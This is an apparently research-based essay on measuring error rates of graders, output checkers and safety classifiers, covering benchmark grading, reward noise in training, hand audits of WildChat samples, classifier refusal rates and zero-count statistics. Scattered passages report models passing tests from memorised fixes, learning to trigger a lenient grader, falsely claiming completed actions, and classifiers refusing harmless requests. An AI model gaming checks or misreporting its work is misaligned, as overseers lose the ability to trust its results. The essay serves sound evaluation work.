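Suppose a model truly solves a share s of tasks, the grader has a false-positive rate f, and it accepts a share a of wrong answers. Then

measured score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × a = a + s × (1 − f − a)

If a grader rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model that solves 80% of tasks scores 57%, and one that solves 60% scores 44%. The grader's errors reduce the difference between the models from 20 points to 13. If those errors are equally likely for all models, the better model still scores higher.

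Strict tests do not affect all models equally, because a model that has memorized the developers' fix can pass them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly call for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model that programmed equally well but had not seen the fixes would fail most of the 31 tasks, which together are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark.

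SWE-bench Pro's scores also suggest that some models pass such tasks more often than others. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 24% of tasks with these faults rejected every correct solution, no model could legitimately have scored much above 76%. Some models must have passed faulty tasks, whether by luck, by following a project's conventions or from memory.

When a grader's verdicts are used as training rewards, its false positives also affect what the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. If the errors are random, the factor 1 − f − a from the formula above also scales the learning signal. The model learns nothing if this factor is zero and learns to give wrong answers if it is negative.

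False rejections are common in mathematics, where a simple program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct. Because this is a share of the rejected answers, it does not give the false-positive rate. The same study found that correcting the false rejections raised the trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

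Common training methods sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. A grader that rejects everything would therefore make its task useless for training without teaching anything false, but one that rejects only some correct answers can teach the model irrelevant habits. In one experiment, a grader rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

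False rejections can do much less harm when they only make an agent recheck its work. Cuadron and Gupta had two models carry out 20 programming requests in a row and told them at random that some correct work had failed. About 98% of the unnecessary repair attempts left the work correct. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of projects completed by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of having a grader.

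### What a looser grader lets through

Removing strict tests would reduce false rejections, but the same graders already accept wrong answers. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches by one SWE-bench system, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. It also cites a study in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method of adding tests to catch incorrect patches that pass the existing tests. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. Before that count, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests depended on how the reference solution happened to work. They revised or removed those tests, but some of the 2,184 patches may still be correct.

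Half of the implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were correct. The code reviews show that changing strictness alone can achieve little.

| Reviewer | Correct code rejected | Wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4% | 40.4% |

The two error rates of a reviewer that guessed at random would add up to 100%, however strict it was. Claude Opus 5.5's add up to 84.8%, and the others come within four points of 100%. GPT-6 Astra was far stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 but hardly better at telling correct code from wrong. Yin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between the two kinds of error when they raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort for writing tool-call graders. In one setup, the new graders accepted 63 more valid solutions and rejected none that the old ones had accepted,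 but they also accepted 128 more invalid solutions and newly rejected only three.

In training, accepting wrong answers usually does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with two runs, both with 1 − f − a equal to 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 under an accurate grader. The damage is much greater if the model can learn to trigger the error. When a grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

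Some repairs reduce false rejections without making the whole grader more lenient. For the Pylint task, a test could run pyreverse and check its output, whatever the functions are called. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes another repair, which keeps a fast rule-based grader for mathematics and uses a small language model to recheck only the answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar system that raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The second grader can only add acceptances, so the rate to measure is how often it accepts wrong answers. Nobody has reported that rate for that system.

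## Sampling real model responses and judging the flags by hand

Liu could treat every flag on a replayed tool output as false because nobody had planted an instruction there. But any of a model's real answers may break the rule, so people have to read some of them and decide whether they do. This is slower than the methods described so far, but it measures a checker on the kinds of text it will read in use, in the same proportions.

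The measurement has five steps:

1. Freeze the checker, including its word lists, thresholds and prompts, and change nothing until the count is finished.
2. Draw responses at random from logs or from a public collection of conversations. Searching for the words that the rules look for would fill the sample with likely flags and make the false-positive rate look much too high.
3. Run the checker on every response and keep its verdicts where the reviewers cannot see them.
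4. Take a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the passed ones, shuffle them together, and have at least two people judge them against a written definition of the violation.
5. Group the false positives by cause and count each class.

Reviewers need to see everything the checker read. The classifiers for Claude Opus 5 also check memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them, as Anthropic explains to users. A reviewer who saw only the user's message and the answer might call such a flag baseless.

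It helps to set part of the sample aside, unread, before starting, so that the developer can test any later repairs on held-out text.

### What the public collections contain

A company's own logs are the best source because they match what its checker will read. Developers without logs can use two large public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their transcripts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is about the same size, and its conversations come from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

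The table combines details from two later studies, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) for WildChat and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| | WildChat, first release | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | Mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 models |
| English conversations | 478,498 of 1,039,785 | 777,453 of one million |
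| Extra data | Location, hashed internet address, request headers | Moderation verdict for each message, marker for redacted personal data |

People in LMSYS-Chat-1M were often testing the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* found that they tended to open with adversarial or explicit prompts. A content filter would therefore encounter more violations there than in an office assistant, and probably more provocative but acceptable text. Subjects also differ between datasets. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, shows a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and one of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat. WildChat also has more creative writing, so a checker that mistakes fiction for the model's own statements would probably do worse on it.

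A few heavy users can distort a random sample. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used WildChat-4.8M, a larger release that runs to July 2025. One cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 IP addresses, an average of more than 200 each. The researchers also dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the traffic that did not look like conversation. Without such steps, the same false positive could appear in dozens of near-identical responses. Taking one response per address prevents this in WildChat, but doing so is harder in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has limited metadata, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes.

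Every exclusion also narrows what the result covers. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* left out immediate refusals and conversations marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable before sampling. That suited a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but a deployed checker also runs on the excluded kinds, and a false-positive rate measured without them would not apply to them.

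The chatbots in these collections mostly just wrote text, which is their biggest difference from current products. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, searched both collections for requests to do something later, such as sending a reminder, and human reviewers rejected every candidate. The invented rule about passing tests would have the same problem because these chatbots had no test runs to report, so a developer of such a checker needs logs from agents.

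### Why reviewers must also read what the checker passed

Suppose a checker checks 10,000 responses, flags 300 and passes 9,700. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged responses and find 60 real violations, so the precision is about 60%. Reading more flagged responses would make that estimate more exact but would not measure recall, because every violation the checker missed is among the 9,700 responses it passed.

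The reviewers therefore also read 200 passed responses and find two violations. Each flagged response they read stands for three, and each passed response stands for 48.5. Multiplying by these weights gives estimates for the whole pool:

estimated number in the pool = sum over both groups of (group size / number read) × number found

| | Found by reviewers | Weight | Estimate for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
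| Flagged, real violation | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Flagged, acceptable | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Passed, real violation | 2 | 48.5 | 97 |
| Passed, acceptable | 198 | 48.5 | 9,603 |

The recall is 180 / 277, or 65%, and the false-positive rate is 120 / 9,723, or 1.2%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 17%. Both would be far too high, because flagged responses make up a third of the sample but only 3% of the pool.

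The recall estimate changes a lot with one more or one fewer violation among the 200 passed responses. If the reviewers had found one, it would have been 79%, and with three it would have been 55%. The false-positive rate would have stayed at 1.2% in both cases. When violations are rare, nearly all passed responses are acceptable, so a developer who cares only about false alarms can estimate their rate quite well by reading just the flagged responses.

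Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited a detector this way in *CogEEGAgent*. Their agent analyses EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and the detector checks the agent's reports for overclaims. On tasks designed to have no real effect, the detector flags a report that uses the language of a significant result if it finds no p-value below 0.05 in the log.

The detector raised four flags in 3,100 runs, and none was correct. Three were on sentences about what the agent planned to do, which the detector misclassified as findings. The fourth was on a claim of a significant result, which a statistical test had returned with a p-value of 0.006. That flag was wrong even if the effect wasn't real, because the detector's rule covers only claims without support.

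Four false flags in 3,100 runs is 0.13%, but that denominator is too large. Only 15 of the benchmark's 50 tasks are designed to have no effect, so the detector could not have flagged most of the runs. The three flags on plans also came from repeats of a single task, so they are closer to one false positive than to three. Hou and colleagues judged the flagged reports themselves, knowing that the detector had flagged each one. They audited only flagged reports, so the audit does not measure how many overclaims the detector missed.

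### A checker for promises that a chatbot cannot keep

Tang and colleagues had people judge both flagged and unflagged responses. They define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that the chatbot cannot carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a program that runs only when the user writes. Their checker uses a language model to find promises in a response, then applies fixed rules to decide whether the chatbot could keep them with its tools. They also use the model to find false claims of having done something.

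The researchers gave four small open-weight models 293 requests, with varying tools and instructions, and ran the checker on their responses. When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, the checker counted 45.9% of responses as failures.

Two annotators then labelled 300 responses without seeing the checker's verdicts, and both of them read 100 of these. Half the sample came from responses in which the checker had found a promise or a false claim, and half from the rest. Against these labels, the checker had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.69. Its typical error was to report an empty promise where the annotators saw a refusal or a question.

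The recall figure appears to pool both halves of the sample without weights. If fewer than half of all responses were in the group with promises or false claims, the sample underweighted failures among the rest, and recall for the full set could be lower than 0.92.

Tang and colleagues used the checker's precision to put a lower limit on their main result. If 31% of the flags are false and the checker missed no failures, the true failure rate is 45.9% × 0.69, or about 32%. They report 31.5%, presumably because they used the unrounded precision. The true rate would be higher if the checker missed any failures.

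The calculation also assumes that precision without tools equals the average precision over all setups. Failures were most common without tools, and precision normally rises with prevalence, so this assumption probably makes the limit lower than necessary. On text where failures are rarer than in the labelled sample, the same multiplication would give too high a figure.

The researchers' own test on WildChat shows how large that error can be. They removed conversations in which a few users had connected the model to software that carried out its commands. In the rest, the chatbots had no tools, so every promise to act later was empty. From nearly 50,000 English responses, the researchers ran the checker on all 6,569 that contained wording such as "I'll" or "remind you", and on a random 1,994 of the others. Selecting by keyword is acceptable here because each of the 1,994 counts as more than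 twenty responses in the estimate, which gives responses without the keywords their proper weight. Those responses account for about 14% of the responses with a detected promise, though that share probably rests on very few detections among the 1,994.

The checker flagged 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 responses. People examined 49 of these flags and judged seven to be real, a precision of 14.3%. Most of the others were either promises inside something the user had asked for, such as a story, an email or a line in a role-play, or remarks about what the chatbot was going to do in the same reply. The checker's instructions explicitly exclude both, and it had classified all 15 worked examples of the definition correctly.

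Precision was much lower on WildChat even though the checker raised far fewer false alarms there. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 7% of acceptable responses across the whole benchmark but only about 0.15% on WildChat. Every benchmark request asks for something to happen later, so even acceptable answers tend to discuss reminders and follow-ups. Few WildChat users asked for anything like that, so false alarms were rarer, but the rate of real empty promises fell by a larger factor, which lowered precision. Applying the benchmark's precision of 0.69 to WildChat would have given about 1.9 empty promises per 1,000 responses, nearly five times the 0.39 that the human check implies.

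### Refusal rates on production traffic

Developers of safety classifiers can measure them on live traffic, and Anthropic has published such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models trained to block requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They then expanded the written list of harmless topics that guides the training examples, and reset the thresholds. With these and other changes, the rate for the same subject matter fell to about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations.

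Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report lower rates for newer systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested their final system for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it processed real traffic without affecting what users saw. A first stage that used little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The three other systems in their comparison flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%.

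Cunningham and colleagues present the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an improvement, but the two figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, and the 0.05% is a share of queries. If a conversation contained five queries with independent errors, 0.05% per query would become about 0.25% per conversation. The older classifier also covered a different set of forbidden subjects, which included only chemical weapons.

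Like the block rates in any operating log, these figures may include correct flags. This hardly matters when the rate is 44%, but it could matter a lot when the rate is 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. If one query in 5,000 really broke the rule and the system caught them all, 40% of its flags would be correct. Only judging the flags by hand could show how far the false-positive rate is below the published figure.

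Both papers also used WildChat to set thresholds, which allows a rough test of how well a public collection predicts live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The WildChat rate was about 1.4 times the production rate for one system and 2.6 times for the other. WildChat predicted the rate on production traffic much better than ordinary prose predicted the rate on tool outputs in Liu's work, presumably because WildChat and production traffic both consist of conversations with a chatbot.

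False-positive rates on constructed prompts can differ from those on real traffic. Sharma and colleagues allowed the classifiers to add up to five percentage points to the false-positive rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but only half a point on multi-turn WildChat conversations. These were limits set in advance, not measured rates, but a system tuned under them added only 0.38 points on live traffic. The general-purpose classifiers described earlier had false-positive rates of 4.8% and 13.1% on constructed test sets, though they enforce different rules and nobody ran them on this traffic.

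Few real users write such tricky prompts, but testing on them can show which users a classifier will inconvenience. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on overall traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested a component that reads the model's internal activations against separate classifiers, with all of them set to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat. The component flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could therefore have many requests refused even if the average refusal rate across all users stayed at 0.05%.

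Published rates for more recent products are harder to interpret. Anthropic tuned the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model conservatively and reports that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request in ordinary use may be far below 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed over to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in a benchmark index. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI says only that it expects its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

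Nearly all of the 8% are false alarms in the everyday sense, since people who run benchmarks are not planning attacks. But some may be correct by Anthropic's definition, which counts a flag as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's scope. A flag on a harmless biology question is therefore correct if the question is within scope, and Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Reviewers have to know whether they are judging harm or scope, or they will report different rates for the same flags.

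### Disputed labels, model judges and private logs

Some responses remain ambiguous even with a written definition. In one of Tang and colleagues' setups, the chatbot had a tool for scheduling reminders and often replied with a question such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" The checker flagged this as a promise that the chatbot had not backed up by calling the tool. The researchers decided that such replies only ask for information, which lowered the share of promises made without the necessary call from 16.4% to 7.6%.

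One solution is to let reviewers mark a flag as unclear and to calculate the precision twice, counting the unclear flags first as false and then as correct. If 100 flags include 55 correct, 35 false and 10 unclear, the precision is between 55% and 65%. Leaving out the unclear flags would give 61% and hide this uncertainty.

Clear instructions reduce disagreement. The annotators in *Empty Commitments* had a written guide that listed what counts as a promise, gave examples, and set the order in which to apply the rules. They agreed on the type of response with a kappa of 0.94, compared with 0.47 when Kwon relabelled the FACTWASH notes. High agreement shows that two people can apply a definition in the same way, but another definition could still produce very different labels. When Tang and colleagues compared their checker's promise detector with the labels in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday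 conversations, kappa was only 0.10. DailyDialog's category also includes accepting or declining an offer, which their definition leaves out.

Language models can judge many more responses than people can, but they may make the same mistakes as the checker. Tang and colleagues used one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, both to find promises and to judge responses. If they had used it to review its own flags on WildChat, it might well have confirmed many of the 42 that people rejected. The moderation verdicts in LMSYS-Chat-1M also come from an automatic checker, so using them as labels measures only how often the two checkers agree.

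A model that selects the test text can also hide false positives. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to pick out harmless chemistry questions from WildChat. If that model labels the same borderline questions dangerous as the classifier does, those questions never enter the harmless set, and the measured false-positive rate is too low. People should check a sample of the model's decisions, including cases where it agrees with the classifier, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss every error the two share.

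Privacy limits how much of this work outsiders can repeat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* could not release its main data, which came from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so it repeated its analyses on WildChat. Outsiders cannot read the flagged Claude.ai conversations to see which flags were correct. Removing personal data makes logs easier to share but useless for testing some rules. After card numbers are redacted, nobody can measure how often a rule mistakes a parcel number for a card number, because the redaction may have removed parcel numbers too.

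Tang and colleagues published the benchmark responses and human labels but kept the checker's output on WildChat private because it contains quotes from users' conversations. If a collection is public, researchers can instead publish each conversation's identifier with the reviewer's verdict and the cause of the error. Anyone who has downloaded the collection can then look up the text and challenge the verdict.

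## What zero false positives in a sample proves

If a frozen checker flags nothing in a random sample of acceptable responses, its false-positive rate on all such responses could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors. The highest plausible rate depends mainly on the sample size.

### The upper limit after a zero

A checker with a false-positive rate of p and independent errors passes n acceptable outputs in a row with probability

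(1 − p)^n

With a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 528 acceptable outputs has a 59% chance of containing no false positive. The chance shrinks as p grows, and by convention statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a zero less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the same equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and advises surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero.

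| Acceptable outputs, none flagged | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 528 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing 2,995 acceptable outputs with none flagged. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much harm each false alarm does.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no false positives. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Finding one false positive among the 528 outputs instead of none would raise the limit only from 0.57% to 0.90%.

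A false-positive rate near zero can still mean low precision. *The First Positive* describes a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct, but if the rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9% are. The rule of three allows a rate of three in 13,000, which would lower the precision to 1.7%.

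An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire when used in further calculations. An operator who applied the 0.57% limit to a million acceptable outputs a day would plan for 5,700 false alarms a day and might reject a checker that raises only ten.

The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior that describes which rates seemed plausible beforehand. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After no false positives in 528 outputs, two common choices give expected rates of 0.19% and 0.09%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore favours a prior based on what people already know about the case.

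### No flag in 528 strings

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero of this kind. The benchmark tests whether agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. Part of it is unpublished, and every item in that part has a canary attached, which is an invented string of 28 characters. A model that reproduces the canary has probably seen benchmark text.

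A detector searches each set of submitted results for the canary and for near copies of it, using a similarity score based on the number of characters that would have to change. A score of 0.85, which corresponds to about four changes, triggers a flag. Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 strings that models had written without the canary in their prompts. Any flag would have been a false positive, and the detector raised none.

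The count alone doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.57%, which would make the detector useless. One run of the benchmark's core set contains 1,080 decisions, so at that rate the detector would raise about six false flags per run, and a single flag is enough to mark the whole submission. Keeping the chance of a false flag below 5% per run would require a much lower rate, and proving that rate by counting alone would take about 63,000 strings without a flag.

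The similarity scores are much better evidence than the count. The highest score in the 528 strings was 0.308, far below 0.85, and ordinary text is unlikely to come within four characters of an arbitrary 28-character string. Morla and colleagues also calculate that random characters would almost never form the canary by chance, but they call the measured rate "the number to trust". They are right to distrust a calculation that treats text as random characters, but a low rate is believable because of the wide margin in the scores. A pattern rule that either matches or doesn't provides no such margin, so its developer has only the count.

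The 528 strings also differ from the submissions the detector will check. They are the benchmark's own case descriptions and titles, plus answers to a separate question about what certain names suggest. A submission is mainly decisions and scores. The 0.57% limit therefore applies to submissions only if the detector has the same false-positive rate on both kinds of text.

### Why the limit means nothing for fixtures

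The formula assumes that the chance of seeing zero false positives is (1 − p)^n. For fixtures, that chance is 100% whatever p is, because the developer revises the rules until every fixture passes. Each of Dhuri's code checkers passed eleven known-good snippets, for which the formula would give an upper limit of 23.8% on the false-positive rate. That figure is meaningless, because a checker that wrongly flags half of all real code could pass the same eleven snippets.

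Kwon's results show how misleading such a limit can be. FACTWASH flagged none of the 20 acceptable notes in the adversarial set, so the formula gives a limit of 13.9%, but Kwon measured a false-positive rate of 29% on real notes.

Hand-written examples are not a random sample of any population, even if nobody used them to adjust the rules. Morla and colleagues make this point about their own case descriptions, which suit a comparison of names because each case serves as its own control. They call the same design wrong for estimating a rate in any real population.

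Even with a proper random sample, what a zero proves depends on how carefully people looked for errors. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients it followed and for how long. For an output checker, thoroughness mostly concerns adjudication. If reviewers recognise only half of the false positives they read, the upper limit on the false-positive rate doubles, and finding none in 528 acceptable outputs supports a limit no lower than 1.1%.

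The formula can also give an upper limit on the share of flags that are false, if n is the number of flags checked instead of the number of acceptable outputs. Dhuri read 18 randomly chosen flags and judged all of them correct, which gives a limit of 15.3%. Because there were only 171 flags in all, a more exact calculation lowers the limit to 24 false flags, or 14%.

Reading a larger share of a finite pool lowers the limit further. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city, where hearing of none from 99% of the population is stronger evidence that there were none than hearing of none from 10%. If Dhuri had read all 171 flags, no sampling uncertainty would remain about those flags, but some would remain about flags on the next batch of code.

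### Responses that share errors

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent. Multiple responses to one prompt violate this assumption because the model tends to repeat phrasing, and the checker then makes the same mistake each time, as happened in Hou and colleagues' EEG benchmark.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If a sample consists of clusters of m outputs each, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster, then

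design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The sample size divided by the design effect is the number of independent outputs that would give about as much information. When false positives are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that the checker wrongly flags a second output from a cluster, given that it wrongly flagged the first.

If the 528 outputs came in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The outputs would then count as only 96 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 3.1%. The exact limit depends on how the errors are spread, and 3.1% is close to the worst case for that correlation. If all the errors came from a few prompts, each with half of its responses wrongly flagged, the limit would be about 2.8%.

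The developer cannot estimate ρ from a sample without false positives, because it contains no errors to compare. They have to take a value from similar data or assume the worst case, in which the checker wrongly flags either every output in a cluster or none. Each cluster then counts as one observation, and 53 clusters give an upper limit of 5.5% on the false-positive rate.

AgentFairBench's control corpus is clustered too. Its 84 case descriptions and their titles make up 168 strings. The other 360 or so are answers to the question about names, all from the same prompt template. If those answers counted as one output, the corpus would shrink to 169 outputs, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 1.8%.

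Morla and colleagues also show how much dependence can matter. They split their hiring results into eight sets, one for each combination of four models and two halves of the candidates. In seven of the eight, the names associated with white men received the lowest scores. If the sets were independent, such a result would have a probability of 0.00002 by chance. But all four models had judged the same candidates under the same names, so Morla and colleagues prefer to count only the two halves as independent, which gives a probability of 0.028.

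The best remedy is to collect one response to each of many prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten responses to each of 300 prompts give a limit of about 0.55%, while one response to each of 3,000 prompts gives 0.10%. Samples should also be spread across other features that texts share. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered on particular websites, so a sample of web pages should include many sites.

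The checker can also make the same error on many responses from one model, for instance if the model has a stock phrase that triggers the checker. A sample from a single model puts an upper bound on the false-positive rate for that model only, and adjusting for a design effect can't correct for the missing models.

### Kinds of false positive that have not appeared yet

Some false positives are hard to anticipate. Morla and colleagues screened their case descriptions for words that reveal a person's age, and the screen flagged "40-year-old" where it described a parking structure. A researcher who finds a few such false positives in a sample can use them to estimate how many more remain.

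Take the invented rule that flags unsupported claims that all tests pass. Suppose its developer reads 2,000 acceptable responses and finds 48 false positives.

| False-positive class | Responses |
|---|---|
| Plan | 16 |
| Negation | 12 |
| Hypothetical | 8 |
| Code comment | 5 |
| Quotation | 3 |
| Report of what someone else said | 1 |
| Title of a tutorial | 1 |
| Sentence in a translation exercise | 1 |
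| Dialogue in a story | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the classes that appear exactly once:

share of responses in unseen classes ≈ number of classes that appear once / number of responses

Four classes appear once, so about 4 / 2,000 = 0.2% of responses belong to false-positive classes that the developer has not yet seen.

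This works because a new response from the same source is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the 2,000. The removed response's false-positive class is missing from the other 1,999 only if that response is one of the four single cases, which has a probability of 4 in 2,000. A new response therefore has about the same chance of belonging to an unseen class.

If the developer repaired the rule perfectly for all nine classes, the false-positive rate would fall from about 2.4% to about 0.2%. The estimate is rough, because with only four single cases the true share could easily be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. It also rests on several assumptions:

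- The responses are independent random draws from the text that the checker will read. If the sample had included ten near-identical responses about the tutorial, that class would no longer count as a single case, and the estimate would drop to 0.15% although the developer had learned nothing new.
- Each false positive belongs to one class, and the classes have a sensible width. Putting the last four rows into one class called "other people's words" would reduce the estimate to zero. The most useful definition of a class is a group of errors that one repair would remove.
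- The mix of text stays the same. A new product feature can bring in kinds of response that the original source never contained.

The estimate doesn't help when the sample contains no false positives. No class appears exactly once, so the formula gives zero, and the developer has to use the upper limit of 3/n instead.

### Reusing a held-out corpus

Suppose the developer now repairs all nine classes and reruns the checker on the same 2,000 responses, and it flags none of them. This result is not evidence about other text because the corpus is no longer held out, so the rule of three cannot be used to limit the false-positive rate to 0.15%. Even if every repair works perfectly on new text, the Good–Turing estimate for the unseen classes alone is 0.2%, or about four false positives in 2,000 new responses.

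One corpus in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) consists of 630 cases that a project team wrote after freezing its rules for agent actions. The team then used those cases to add missing rules, so Yang treats the 6.1% of violations that the rules still miss as a result after repairs, not a test on unseen cases.

Reusing a sample can mislead even if nobody reads the flagged texts. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans for a link with acne, one colour at a time, until one colour seems to have an effect. Similarly, a developer might test 20 versions of a checker on the same 528 outputs and release one that raises no false alarms. If every version had a true false-positive rate of 0.57% and their errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version raised no false alarms.

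Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They then kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, but only about 50% on new data. Because the held-out set was used to choose the attributes, accuracy on that set was no longer a reliable estimate of accuracy on new data.

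Their solution, Thresholdout, lets an analyst question the held-out set only through a program. For an output checker, the analyst would submit each new version, and the program would compare its false-positive rates on the training and held-out texts:

answer = training rate, if |held-out rate − training rate| ≤ T + noise

answer = held-out rate + noise, otherwise

T is a fixed tolerance, and the noise is a small random number, drawn anew each time. When the rates are close, the analyst learns only that. Each time they differ too much, the analyst learns a little about the held-out texts, and the answer uses one unit of a fixed budget, B. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

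Dwork and colleagues prove that this prevents overfitting if the held-out set is large enough. To keep the answers for m versions within τ of the true rates with probability 1 − β, a set of the following order is sufficient:

B × ln(m / β) / τ²

Because m appears only inside a logarithm, an analyst can test many versions. But τ is squared, so measuring small rates takes many texts. For 100 versions, a budget of one and an accuracy of one percentage point with 95% probability, the constants in the proof require about 138 million texts. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough in their experiment.

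That experiment used a tolerance of four percentage points, which is too coarse for most output checkers. If a checker flagged none of the training texts and 3% of the held-out ones, Thresholdout would usually return a rate of zero, because the difference is within the tolerance. Thresholdout also keeps the held-out texts hidden, so a developer could use it to compare versions of a checker but could not read the false positives to work out how to fix them.

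Dwork and colleagues describe another method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions. These answers reveal little about the held-out set, so the developer has less information to fit the rules to. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a later mechanism that also returns only yes or no and works for a wider range of hypotheses than the reusable holdout.

The same reasoning leads to a simple correction for zero counts. Suppose a developer learns only whether each version raised any false positive on the held-out corpus, and stops at the first version that raised none. If the developer allows at most k attempts, the 95% upper limit becomes

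upper limit = 1 − (0.05 / k)^(1/n)

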